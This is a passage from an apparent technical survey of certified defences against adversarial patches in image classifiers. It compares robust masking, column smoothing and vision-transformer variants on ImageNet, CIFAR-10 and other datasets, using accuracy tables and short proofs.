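| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
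| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

Always deleting the most suspicious region (T = 0) lowers clean accuracy by half a point. Raising the threshold weakens the certificate quickly, because a wrong class's upper bound grows from t to 2.5t at T = 0.6 and 5t at T = 0.8. The gap in the lower bound also means the certified figures for intermediate thresholds may be too high, which strengthens the case for T = 0.

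Deletion barely lowers accuracy because these photographs contain evidence in many places. Xiang and colleagues deleted a 6×6 window at each position in turn and classified the rest. Average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.9% without deletion, and 7.3% of images had at least one position where deletion led to a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10 that share was 27.0%, so the network often depends on one small part of the image.

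### Masking compared with the position-aware vote check

In the earlier row of votes, which repeats the pattern true, true, false, a patch can touch any three neighbours. With n repeats, the true class has 2n − 2 votes outside the patch and the wrong class has n − 1. Robust masking removes another two true votes, so it certifies the row if 2n − 4 is greater than n − 1. Four repeats are enough, while the position-aware check needs five.

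| Repeats | True and false votes after the worst attack, without masking | Lowest true score and highest false score, with masking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5, fails | 2 and 2, tie |
| 4 | 6 and 6, fails | 4 and 3, passes |
| 5 | 8 and 7, passes | 6 and 4, passes |

Masking can never do worse than the position-aware check on the same votes, as long as T is 0 and both consider the same windows. Let A and B be the votes for the true class and a rival outside the patch's window, and let k be the number of positions in a window. The position-aware check requires

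A > B + k,

because the patch may give the rival k new votes. Masking requires

A > B + d,

where d is the number of true votes in the strongest remaining window. Each position holds at most one vote for the true class, so d cannot exceed k. Every map that meets the first condition therefore meets the second. The argument also works for fractional scores between 0 and 1.

The advantage is k − d, which is zero whenever all the votes in some window outside the patch are for the true class. This is probably common in easy images, so masking should mainly help when the correct votes are scattered.

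Masking also changes the classifier's predictions. For example, if five votes fall in the order false, true, true, true, false and the window is three positions wide, a simple count returns the true class by 3 to 2. Masking deletes all three true votes but only one of the false ones, so the wrong class wins by 1 to 0. A small object could cause the same problem, since its evidence may fit inside one window. The two classifiers still agree on every image that the position-aware check certifies, because both certificates also cover the unpatched image.

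### The results

Xiang and colleagues applied robust masking to BagNet-17 and to Levine and Feizi's column-smoothed networks. In the column-smoothed networks, each band's output is one position in a one-dimensional map. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The column-voting figures are from Xiang and colleagues' measurements.

| Dataset and patch | BagNet-17 with masking | Columns with masking | Columns with voting |
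|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% of pixels | 55.1% / 32.3% | 44.1% / 19.7% | 44.4% / 17.7% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 43.6% / 15.7% | 44.4% / 14.0% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 54.1% / 19.7% | 43.0% / 12.5% | 44.4% / 11.2% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 92.1% / 79.9% | 92.1% / 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% (5×5) | 83.9% / 47.3% | 84.6% / 57.7% | 83.9% / 56.2% |

The last two columns use the same networks, so they come closest to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule. Masking adds between 0.8 and 2 points of certified accuracy. Part of this gain comes from replacing votes with the network's confidence in each class, a number from 0 to 1. When Xiang and colleagues masked plain votes, certified accuracy was 56.8% on CIFAR-10 and 79.4% on ImageNette, only 0.6 and 0.3 points above voting. Levine and Feizi reported 57.6% for column voting on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 57.7% for masking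 with confidences.

BagNet-17's 12-point lead over column voting on ImageNet has more to do with the network and its training than with masking. After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet for 20 more epochs, deleting the window with the most evidence for the true class. This forces the network to find evidence elsewhere in the image, as it must during certification. Against 2% patches, the extra training raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0%. Without it, masking would have beaten Clipped BagNet's 7.1% but not column voting's 14.0%. The column networks did not get this training because they learn from one band at a time.

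Masking does let BagNet use raw scores safely, which is a large advantage. When Xiang and colleagues masked BagNet-17's votes instead, certified accuracy on ImageNette fell from 86.7% to 74.1% and clean accuracy from 95.0% to 85.8%. They attribute this to BagNet's training, which adds up raw scores. BagCert shows that a network trained to vote can do much better.

Neither masking nor BagCert is consistently better. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* lists 45.3% clean and 22.7% certified accuracy for BagCert, using figures supplied by its authors. Both are lower than the results for BagNet-17 with masking. On CIFAR-10, BagCert's 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy beat both versions of PatchGuard. The networks differ too much for these results to show which aggregation rule is better. For CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues enlarged the images sixfold before giving them to BagNet-17, so each 17-pixel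 square is less than three original pixels wide, while BagCert's regions are seven pixels wide.

PatchGuard's best CIFAR-10 result comes from the column networks, which are weak against short, wide patches. Metzen and Yatsura therefore don't consider column smoothing or its masked version a general defence.

The search for windows adds little time when there are few classes, but the time grows with the number of classes because each has its own window. On ImageNette, masking raised BagNet-17's time per image from 12.1 to 16.6 milliseconds. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 44.2 milliseconds for masking, compared with 12.0 for Clipped BagNet, which needs no search. Defences that mask the image itself later outperformed both approaches, and *PatchCURE* (2023) describes one of them as the state of the art for recovering predictions.

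### Is voting a special case of PatchGuard?

Xiang and colleagues present PatchGuard as a general framework that includes the earlier defences. Setting T to 1 turns off deletion. PatchGuard then becomes column or block smoothing if the scores are votes, or Clipped BagNet if they pass through that defence's tanh function. Xiang and colleagues also count BagCert and randomised cropping as instances of the framework, because both limit what each score depends on and then combine the scores by voting.

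This describes the classifiers correctly, but the proof for masking does not extend to voting. At T = 1, the upper bound t/(1 − T) becomes infinite, so certified accuracy was zero at that setting. Voting needs a separate proof, based on the cap on each vote. The defences all limit how many scores can be corrupted and use an aggregation rule that can tolerate those scores. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence for systems that locate objects in images, lists clipping, masking and majority voting as options for that rule.

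Xiang and colleagues attribute column smoothing's weaker results mainly to the fact that its certificate does not account for where the votes are. The position-aware check removes that weakness without deleting anything, so the weakness alone is not a reason to prefer masking.

### The dispute over brittleness

The defender has to choose the window size before seeing an attack. With BagNet-17, a 6×6 window is large enough for patches up to 32 pixels wide. A patch 33 pixels wide can touch 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so at least 13 remain after the deletion. The scores have no cap, so the proof doesn't rule out that one of those 13 decides the result.

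Salman and colleagues call PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle" for this reason. In their comparison, the ImageNet model with a window sized for 1% patches has 32.3% certified accuracy against patches of that size and 0% against patches of 2% or 3%. With vote counting, certified accuracy falls gradually as patches grow.

Xiang and colleagues propose choosing a window larger than necessary. They tested this on ImageNette with BagNet-17. The table gives certified accuracy for each patch size.

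| Window designed for | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% patch | 95.2% | 89.0% | none | none |
| 2% patch | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | none |
| 3% patch | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 4.5% patch | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Column voting | 92.1% | 82.3% | 79.1% | 75.7% |

Using a window designed for 4.5% patches lowers certified accuracy against 1% patches by 3 points, but still beats column voting at all three sizes. These figures rely on a tighter version of the proof. When the window is larger than the area the patch can touch, several window positions cover all of that area, along with some clean evidence. The defence always deletes at least as much evidence as the strongest of these windows contains, so a wrong class's upper bound falls from t to t − q, where q is the clean evidence in that window. With a window for 3% patches, the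 tighter proof raised certified accuracy against 1% patches from 83.0% to 87.1%. Salman and colleagues' comparison doesn't use it. They report the same 19.7% certified accuracy at every patch size for the ImageNet model with a 3% window, which probably understates the model's protection against smaller patches.

The experiment shows that a generous safety margin reduces accuracy only slightly on ImageNette. The reduction is larger on CIFAR-10, where a window designed for 8×8 patches lowered BagNet-17's certified accuracy against 2×2 patches from 63.8% to 52.8%. A larger window raises the limit on patch size but does not remove it. Salman and colleagues are right that the published certificate does not cover patches above that limit, and *PatchCleanser*, which shares two authors with PatchGuard, acknowledges that underestimating the patch size undermines masking defences.

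However, a certified accuracy of zero means that there is no proof, and one is available for the column networks because their confidences cannot exceed 1. Suppose the window covers K columns but the patch touches a larger number, K′. The deleted window holds at least as much evidence as any window inside the touched area, so a wrong class can gain at most K′ − K, or 1 for each extra column. On CIFAR-10, a window of eight columns is designed for 5×5 patches. A patch 6 pixels wide touches nine columns and can raise a wrong class's upper bound by at most 1. The 0% that Salman and colleagues list for this version of PatchGuard against larger patches is therefore a result of the published proof, and a modified proof would certify some of those images. BagNet's raw scores have no such cap, so the objection still applies to BagNet.

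## Why did vision transformers raise certified accuracy?

Robust masking raised column smoothing's certified accuracy by at most 2 points when the networks stayed the same. Salman and colleagues gained much more by replacing the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer, while keeping Levine and Feizi's columns, votes and certificate. With columns 19 pixels wide on 224×224 ImageNet images, certified accuracy against 32×32 patches was 18.3% for a ResNet-50, 31.6% for a transformer of similar size and 38.3% for a larger transformer.

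### How a vision transformer processes an image

A vision transformer (ViT) classifies an image in three steps:

1. It cuts the image into square tiles, typically 16×16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of d numbers called a token. A 224×224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network adds a position code to each token, which records where in the image the tile came from.
2. It passes the tokens through a series of layers that exchange information between them. This exchange is called attention.
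3. A final layer turns the result into one score per class.

In an attention layer with N tokens, the new content of token i is a weighted average,

a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_iN v_N,

where v_j is a transformed copy of token j and the weights add up to 1. The network computes each weight from the contents of the two tokens involved, so it can learn to give blank tiles almost no weight. Between attention steps, fully connected layers transform each token separately.

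This design suits images that are mostly hidden. The average works with any number of tokens, so the network can leave out the blank ones. Attention also lets distant tiles draw on each other in the first layer, even the top and bottom tiles of a column 19 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. A convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from tiles that far apart, and in those layers its windows keep mixing visible pixels with blank ones.

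Salman and colleagues broke both undefended transformers and undefended convolutional networks with simple patch attacks, so transformers are not naturally resistant to patches. Any gain in certified accuracy therefore has to come from more accurate votes on the columns.

### Changing only the network

For the main comparison, Salman and colleagues paired each of three transformers with a convolutional network of similar or larger size. They started all six from public weights trained on whole ImageNet photographs, then trained them for 30 passes through the dataset with only one random column of each image visible. The table gives results for 19-pixel-wide columns and 32×32-pixel patches, with times for classifying 1,024 images on one GPU.

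| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 s |
| ViT-T | 5 million | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 s |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |

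On single columns, ViT-S was up to 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50, which fits its 13-point lead in certified accuracy.

The transformers also had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 4 to 6 points against the larger of two patch sizes. ViT-B certified 67.6% of images and Wide ResNet-101-2 certified 62.0%. The comparison with older defences is less reliable. Salman and colleagues label the larger patch 4×4, but the figures they list for column smoothing and PatchGuard are those Xiang and colleagues reported for 5×5 patches, so either the label is wrong or the older defences faced a larger patch.

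### How much of the gain comes from the architecture?

In the ImageNet table, ResNet-50 certified fewer images than ResNet-18, which has less than half as many parameters. A larger network of the same family would normally do better, so the training probably limited ResNet-50's accuracy. Overfitting was one known problem, although early stopping had already reduced it.

Column width also accounted for part of the transformer's lead. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel columns, its certified accuracy rose to about 27%. Most of that gain came from training on the wider columns, since the network trained on 19-pixel columns reached only 19.0% when tested on 37-pixel ones. ViT-S gained just 1.3 points from its best training width. With each network at its best width, the transformer's lead shrinks from 13 points to 6.

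Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, ran a similar comparison with longer training, and their results favour transformers even less. The table shows both sets of results, again for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image. For Chen and colleagues, it shows each network's best result from three column widths.

| Experiment | Convolutional network | Transformer | Transformer's lead |
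|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, width 19 | ResNet-50: 18.3% | ViT-S: 31.6% | 13.3 points |
| Salman and colleagues, best training width | ResNet-50: about 27% | ViT-S: about 33% | about 6 points |
| Chen and colleagues, best width | ResNet-50: 24.7% | ViT-S: 28.6% | 3.9 points |
| Salman and colleagues, width 19 | Wide ResNet-101-2: 28.1% | ViT-B: 38.3% | 10.2 points |
| Chen and colleagues, best width | ResNeXt-101: 36.7% | ViT-B: 31.9% | −4.8 points |

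In the last row, the convolutional network ResNeXt-101 clearly beat the plain transformer, contrary to the usual conclusion that transformers do better. ResNeXt-101 has 89 million parameters, about the same as ViT-B.

With 19-pixel columns, ViT-B itself certified 38.3% of images in one study and 28.7% in the other. That gap of almost 10 points must come from the starting weights, the training or the voting rule. Chen and colleagues used a vote threshold of 0.2, while Salman and colleagues gave each column one vote. Starting weights can matter this much. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie tested two sets of ViT-B weights on images with a small square hidden. The sets had almost equal accuracy on whole images (81.8% and 81.9%), but the second set, DeiT, was trained with more varied image distortions, and its answers stayed correct and consistent on 3 to 11 percentage points more of the images with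 a hidden square. Salman and colleagues started from DeiT weights.

Among the smaller networks, transformers therefore probably have an advantage of perhaps 4 to 6 points. Among the larger ones, the two studies' results differ on which type is better. Li and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" why transformers do better at this task.

### Skipping the hidden tiles

The gain in speed is easier to attribute to the architecture. For an image of h × w pixels and tiles of p × p, there are hw/p² tokens, and the cost of one pass grows in proportion to

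(hw/p²)² d + (hw/p²) d².

The first term is for attention, which compares every pair of tokens. The second is for the fully connected layers, which process tokens one at a time. If the network drops every token whose tile is completely hidden, a column of width b leaves about hb/p² tokens, and the cost becomes

(hb/p²)² d + (hb/p²) d².

Attention takes less compute by a factor of (w/b)², and the fully connected layers by a factor of w/b. The fully connected layers usually account for most of the compute, because d is larger than the number of tokens. For 19-pixel columns, w/b is about 12.

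The real saving is smaller because columns don't line up with tiles. A 19-pixel column always overlaps at least two of the 14 columns of tiles, so the network processes at least 28 tokens, a seventh of the total. The measured times are consistent with this. An undefended ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds to process 1,024 images, so 224 full passes would take about 213 seconds. With dropped tokens, the smoothed ViT-B took 31.5 seconds, 6.8 times faster.

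Dropping tokens barely changed the accuracy on columns, since each remaining token keeps its position code. It doesn't affect the certificate either, because the hidden pixels in a partly visible tile stay blank, so the number of columns a patch can affect is still m + b − 1. If the network received the whole tile instead, a 19-pixel column would in effect be at least 32 pixels wide.

A ViT can skip the blank areas, but a ResNet has to process them. ViT-S was therefore almost 11 times as fast as ResNet-50, and ViT-B was slightly faster than ResNet-18 despite having seven times as many parameters.

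### Using fewer columns

Salman and colleagues also reduced the number of votes by using only every s-th column, which works with any network. As for one row of a region score map, the affected count is then

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉,

with the column width b in place of the receptive field. An appendix to their preprint prints ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉ instead, which leaves out the column width. That cannot be right, because a wider column is more likely to include part of the patch.

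Their results show that they used the correct formula in the experiments. The table compares the two formulas for ViT-B with b = 19 and s = 10.

| Patch width | Correct Δ | Δ as printed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels | 5 | 4 | 36.9% |
| 32 pixels | 5 | 5 | 36.9% |
| 39 pixels | 6 | 5 | 31.4% |

Two patch sizes with the same votes and the same Δ must have the same certified accuracy. The correct formula gives the same Δ for the two smaller patches, and their certified accuracies are equal in the results. The printed formula would instead give the same Δ for the two larger patches. All six networks show the same pattern at this width and stride.

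Rounding up also explains why a stride of 10 lowers certified accuracy more for small patches. A 23-pixel patch touches 18% of the votes when all 224 columns are used but 22% (5 of 23) at stride 10, and certified accuracy falls from 43.8% to 36.9%. A 32-pixel patch touches 22% of the votes in both cases, and certified accuracy falls only from 38.3% to 36.9%.

The formula assumes evenly spaced columns, but the image width of 224 pixels is not a multiple of the stride of 10. If the columns start at positions 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 221, and wrap around the edge, the last start is only 4 pixels before the first. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge then touches six columns, those starting at 211, 221, 1, 11, 21 and 31. The winner would then need a lead of more than 12 votes instead of 10, and the 36.9% for this patch size would be slightly too high. A stride of 7 or 8 avoids the problem because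 both divide 224.

With a stride of 10, ViT-B took 3.15 seconds to process 1,024 images, about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50. ViT-S took about twice as long as the undefended ResNet-50, while the smoothed ResNet-50 had taken more than 200 times as long as the undefended one.

The two shortcuts also made block smoothing practical on ImageNet, where a 224×224 image has 50,176 block positions. For 75×75 blocks, dropping tokens made ViT-S almost five times faster. A stride of 18 in both directions leaves only 13 × 13 = 169 blocks, and certified accuracy was similar to that of the full set. By the corrected formula, a 32×32 patch touches 36 of those 169 blocks, or 21%, compared with 22% of the full set, so rounding does not increase the share of blocks a patch can affect at this stride. Even the full set of blocks certified fewer images than columns did, so the spacing does not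 explain why blocks did worse.

### Training the network to fill in what is hidden

Chen and colleagues' own defence, ECViT, adds a training task in which the transformer has to guess the hidden parts of the image. Guessing a whole photograph from a thin strip is too hard to learn at once, so the task has three stages:

1. The network receives a band covering about 60% of the image and reconstructs the whole image.
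2. It receives a band covering 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%.
3. It receives a column of width b and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

The network predicts a code for each tile instead of the exact pixels. A separate, already trained network supplies the correct codes. At each stage, ECViT also learns to classify the image, and training minimises the classification error plus 1,000 times the reconstruction error. A final round of training uses only columns.

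With 37-pixel columns, ECViT's version of ViT-B reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy against 2% patches. Chen and colleagues' plain ViT-B reached 74.7% and 31.9% after the same number of training rounds. Certified accuracy was 38.8% with one stage of reconstruction and 40.7% with two. The smaller ViT-S gained less than 2 points.

Salman and colleagues' plain ViT-B certified 38.2% at the same column width, which reduces ECViT's gain for ViT-B from 10 points to 3.5 over the best plain version. Some of the reconstruction task's benefit may have come from making up for a weaker starting point.

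ECViT also divides the image into adjacent columns and allows attention only between tokens in the same column, so a single pass can classify all the columns. With 37-pixel columns, up to seven fit side by side, and shifting them one pixel at a time covers all 224 positions in 37 passes. As with dropped tokens, this saves time because the network doesn't process blank tiles. The time for 1,024 images fell from 137 to 41 seconds with 37-pixel columns, and to 17 seconds with 19-pixel ones.

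Li and colleagues found a simpler way to get a similar benefit. Their method, ViP, starts from a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer already trained to reconstruct photographs from a minority of their tiles. During that earlier training, the main network receives only the visible tiles, so it has already been trained with missing tokens before it processes a column. They then trained it using Salman and colleagues' procedure. With 19-pixel columns, certified accuracy against 32×32 patches rose from 38.3% to 40.3%, and doubling the training to 60 rounds raised it to 41.4%.

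A larger network raised certified accuracy further. At a stride of 5, the large version of MAE certified 45.4% of images and the base version 39.6%. The large version's clean accuracy was also 4 points higher, at 74.1%.

### From recovery to detection

ViP uses the same network for certified detection, a weaker guarantee that allows the defence to raise a warning instead of recovering the label. It hides a small square of the image and classifies the rest, repeats this for every position of the square, and raises a warning if the predictions differ.

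Suppose the network classifies every masked copy of the clean image as "cat". If an attacker adds a patch, the square in at least one copy covers it completely. The visible part of that copy is unchanged, so the network still classifies it as "cat". The patch therefore cannot produce a unanimous wrong answer. If it changes the prediction for any other copy, the predictions disagree and the defence raises a warning.

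A 32×32 patch overlaps at most 3×3 tiles, so hiding a 3×3-tile square at each of 144 positions is enough to cover every possible patch location. With an MAE network and no additional training for detection, ViP certified 74.6% of ImageNet images this way. Hiding a vertical band instead takes only 12 positions and still certified 70.6%. Detection is much easier than recovery because the network sees most of the image each time.

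Li and colleagues also considered hiding squares for recovery, but the patch can then affect too many votes. If the hidden square is 200 pixels wide and can wrap around the edges, the visible area is a cross made of one horizontal and one vertical strip, each 24 pixels wide. A 32×32 patch touches about 25% of vertical strips but 43% of crosses, because it can overlap either arm. The winning class would therefore need a lead of 86% of all votes, compared with 49% for a single strip.

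### Newer networks

Smoothing results since 2025 have stayed close to those of ECViT and ViP. Zhou and colleagues used a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, for their CostCert experiments in 2025. In their 2026 comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran VOT, a column-voting method, on a transformer from PatchCURE, a defence that masks the image. The table lists results on ImageNet against 32×32 patches.

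| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B, width 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ECViT, ViT-B, width 37 | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| ViP, MAE base, 60 rounds | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| ViP, MAE large, stride 5 | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| ViT-B with ImageNet-21k weights (2025) | 70.3% | 41.0% |
| The same network with PatchGuard's masking (2025) | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| VOT (2026) | 71.4% | 41.2% |

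The 2025 network's 41.0% is 2.7 points above Salman and colleagues' result for the same architecture and column width, but the newer weights may explain little of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used the position-aware check, while Salman and colleagues required a lead of more than 2Δ regardless of where the votes were. The position-aware check alone had added about 3 points for BagCert, and it would presumably also raise the figures for ECViT and ViP, which use the stricter 2Δ test. PatchGuard's masking added another 2.5 points, slightly more than it had with convolutional networks.

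The gains on ImageNet do not carry over to every task. Zhou and colleagues trained their ViT-B on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes. Against patches covering 2.4% of the image, clean accuracy was 73.0% and certified accuracy was only 30.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has more than twice as many classes, the same method reached 40.7% certified accuracy. Many traffic signs differ only in a digit or a small symbol, which a narrow column may often miss.

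In the 2026 comparison, PatchCURE itself certified 53.4% of ImageNet images with 81.4% clean accuracy, using the same transformer as VOT.

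## How much clean accuracy does a certificate cost?

Clean accuracy and certified accuracy come from the same vote count. Ties aside, a smoothed classifier is correct on an image if the true class leads at all, and certifies it if the lead is at least 2Δ. A larger visible region gives the network more information, so more votes are correct, but it also lets a patch affect more votes, which raises the required lead. Designers have to choose a size that balances these effects, and that choice largely determines how much clean accuracy they give up for the certificate.

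### Column width on CIFAR-10

Against a 5×5 patch, columns b pixels wide give Δ = b + 4, so each extra pixel of width raises the required lead by two votes out of 32. Levine and Feizi tried every width from 1 to 11 pixels. The table lists most of their results for the threshold θ = 0.3.

| Column width | Required lead, out of 32 votes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (31%) | 72.6% | 50.9% |
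| 2 | 12 (38%) | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 3 | 14 (44%) | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 16 (50%) | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 18 (56%) | 85.7% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 20 (63%) | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 24 (75%) | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 10 | 28 (88%) | 91.7% | 49.0% |
| 11 | 30 (94%) | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Widening the columns up to 4 pixels improves both clean and certified accuracy. Beyond that, clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls, slowly at first and then faster. There was little room to extend the sweep, because at 12 pixels the required lead is all 32 votes, and under the tie-breaking rule only unanimous votes for the first class in the list could pass.

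Even when the required lead is 94% of the votes, 45% of images still pass. With one vote per column and no threshold, the figure was 45.9%, so at least 31 of the 32 columns gave the right label on those images. Neighbouring columns, each 11 pixels wide, share ten of their eleven pixel columns, so their votes agree far more often than independent votes would.

Blocks of 18×18 pixels also need a lead of about 94%, but they did worse than wide columns. They certified only 32.5% of images, and their clean accuracy was 93.5%. A likely reason is that some blocks contain only background, whereas a wide column spans the full height of the image.

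On MNIST the trade-off was much worse. Widening the column bands from 2 to 9 pixels raised clean accuracy from 96.8% to 98.8% but cut certified accuracy from 53.2% to 8.2%. At 9 pixels, certification requires a lead of 26 out of 28 votes, which a digit can't reach if the classifier abstains on more than two bands because they are blank.

Levine and Feizi's headline results use the width with the highest certified accuracy. That is the right choice if an attacker targets every image, but not if attacks are rare. Suppose a share p of images, chosen at random, carries a patch. The model's overall accuracy is then at least

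(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × certified accuracy.

By this measure, 8-pixel columns beat 4-pixel columns on CIFAR-10 when fewer than 56% of images carry a patch. Widening the columns to 11 pixels improves the result further only if the share is below 17%.

### Column width on ImageNet

The same trade-off looks much more favourable on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues trained ViT-B on 19-pixel columns of 224×224 images, then tested it on wider columns against 32×32 patches.

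| Column width | Required lead, out of 224 votes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100 (45%) | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| 25 | 112 (50%) | 71.1% | 38.8% |
| 37 | 136 (61%) | 73.2% | 38.2% |

For ViT-B, clean accuracy rose by almost 4 points with no real loss of certified accuracy. Across their six networks, going from 19 to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy by between 3.3 and 6.3 points and changed certified accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7. Chen and colleagues found much the same, with clean accuracy up by 5 to 8 points. Certified accuracy rose slightly in five of their six models and fell by 1.7 points in the sixth, a ResNet-50.

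Salman and colleagues present this as a difference between the two datasets, but part of it may come from the range of column widths. Columns of 19 to 37 pixels cover 8% to 17% of an ImageNet picture, equivalent to about 3 to 5 pixels on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results also change little over that range, with clean accuracy rising by 3.9 points and certified accuracy falling by 0.7. The steep losses on CIFAR-10 come from columns that cover a quarter of the picture or more.

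That can't be the whole explanation, though. Salman and colleagues also trained and certified ViT-S at widths up to 67 pixels, where the required lead is 88% of the votes, and they describe its certified accuracy as largely stable. Extra width may also help ImageNet networks more. When the columns widen from 19 to 37 pixels, an image that barely passed must increase its lead by 36 votes to keep its certificate. That happens if 18 columns switch from the runner-up to the true class, or if 36 switch to the true class from other classes. Such large gains are more plausible where narrow columns leave many votes wrong, as they do with 1,000 classes. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

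The extra clean accuracy requires more computing time. A wider column overlaps more of the transformer's tiles, so ViT-B took 58.7 seconds per 1,024 images with 37-pixel columns and 31.5 seconds with 19-pixel columns.

### Receptive fields and training targets

The receptive field size in a region score map has the same role as the column width in derandomised smoothing. Xiang and colleagues compared three receptive field sizes on ImageNette, using robust masking against patches covering 2% of the image. The values in the worst-case column follow from their proof, in which the true class can lose the evidence in two windows.

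| Receptive field | Positions the true class can lose | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 50 of 729 (7%) | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| 17 pixels | 72 of 676 (11%) | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 33 pixels | 128 of 576 (22%) | 96.3% | 86.0% |

The pattern is the same as for columns on CIFAR-10. Increasing the receptive field from 9 to 17 pixels improves both clean and certified accuracy, while increasing it from 17 to 33 raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowers certified accuracy by 0.7. The best size also depends on the patch. Against 1% patches, the two larger fields have nearly equal certified accuracy (89.0% and 88.9%), so the largest is the better choice because its clean accuracy is higher. Against 3% patches, its certified accuracy is 0.9 points lower. ImageNette has only ten classes, and small receptive fields may hurt accuracy more on the full ImageNet.

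Metzen and Yatsura varied the receptive field of BagCert from 5 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10. Under the count-only condition, the lead needed to certify against a 5×5 patch grows from 16% to 56% of the votes over this range. Their best model has 7-pixel fields and needs a lead of 24%, less than half what the best columns need. Evidently, no single share is ideal for every design.

They also varied BagCert's training target M from 0.25 to 1. Smaller targets generally gave higher clean accuracy, probably because an image stops affecting training once its lead reaches M, so the remaining updates come from images that are still misclassified or only narrowly correct. With M = 1, training keeps pushing easy images towards a unanimous vote.

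With 7-pixel fields, a target of 0.25 corresponds to a lead of 256 votes, just above the 242 needed to certify against a 5×5 patch, but the strongest model used 0.5. Leads are probably smaller on new images than on training images, so a higher target would help.

### Where the accuracy goes

Certified accuracy is lower than an undefended network's clean accuracy for three reasons. The defended network misclassifies some images because it has to classify fragments. It classifies others correctly, but the correct class has too small a lead to certify. Some of those uncertified images are actually safe, but the certificate can't show this because it assumes a worse attack than any patch could carry out.

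Salman and colleagues report results for the same networks with and without smoothing, so their results measure the first two directly. The table is for ImageNet with 19-pixel columns and 32×32 patches.

| Network | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy after smoothing | Certified accuracy | Points lost to smoothing | Correct but uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% | 19.8 | 29.4 |
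| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% | 19.1 | 30.8 |
| ViT-S | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 16.2 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 24.7 | 33.2 |
| ViT-B | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 12.4 | 31.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 33.3 |

The loss from smoothing varies by a factor of two, but the share of images that are correct but uncertified hardly varies. That share was also close to 30 points for the original column smoothing (44.4% clean, 14.0% certified) and for PatchGuard (54.6% and 26.0%). Better networks have raised certified accuracy mainly by classifying more images correctly. Widening ViT-B's columns to 37 pixels only moves images from the group lost to smoothing to the uncertified group, cutting the loss from smoothing to 8.5 points and raising the uncertified share to 35.

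For PatchGuard the first loss splits further. Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-17 costs almost 20 points, and masking costs another 2.

Some papers make the accuracy loss look smaller by comparing the smoothed model with a different undefended network. Salman and colleagues note that ViT-B with 37-pixel columns is only 3 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, and Chen and colleagues compare ECViT's 78.6% with an ordinary ResNet-101. An undefended ViT-B is a fairer baseline, because anyone who can run a smoothed ViT-B can also run an undefended one. Against that baseline, Salman and colleagues' model loses 8.5 points. ECViT probably loses only around 3, since common ViT-B weights reach about 82%.

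Whether a certificate is worth the lost clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. If every patch fools the undefended network, Salman and colleagues' 37-pixel model is sure to make fewer errors overall than that network once about 18% of images carry a patch. For ECViT the figure is about 7%. The real break-even points are lower, because the defended models would still classify many uncertified images correctly under attack, and because an error chosen by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one.

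### Images without enough lead

*Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach* (Huang, 2023) examines the CIFAR-10 images that column smoothing classifies correctly but can't certify. The runner-up class was "dog" for 63% of these cat images, "cat" for 70% of the dogs, and "car" for 58% of the trucks. Huang concludes that the difficult pairs are ones people might also confuse if they saw only a small piece of the image.

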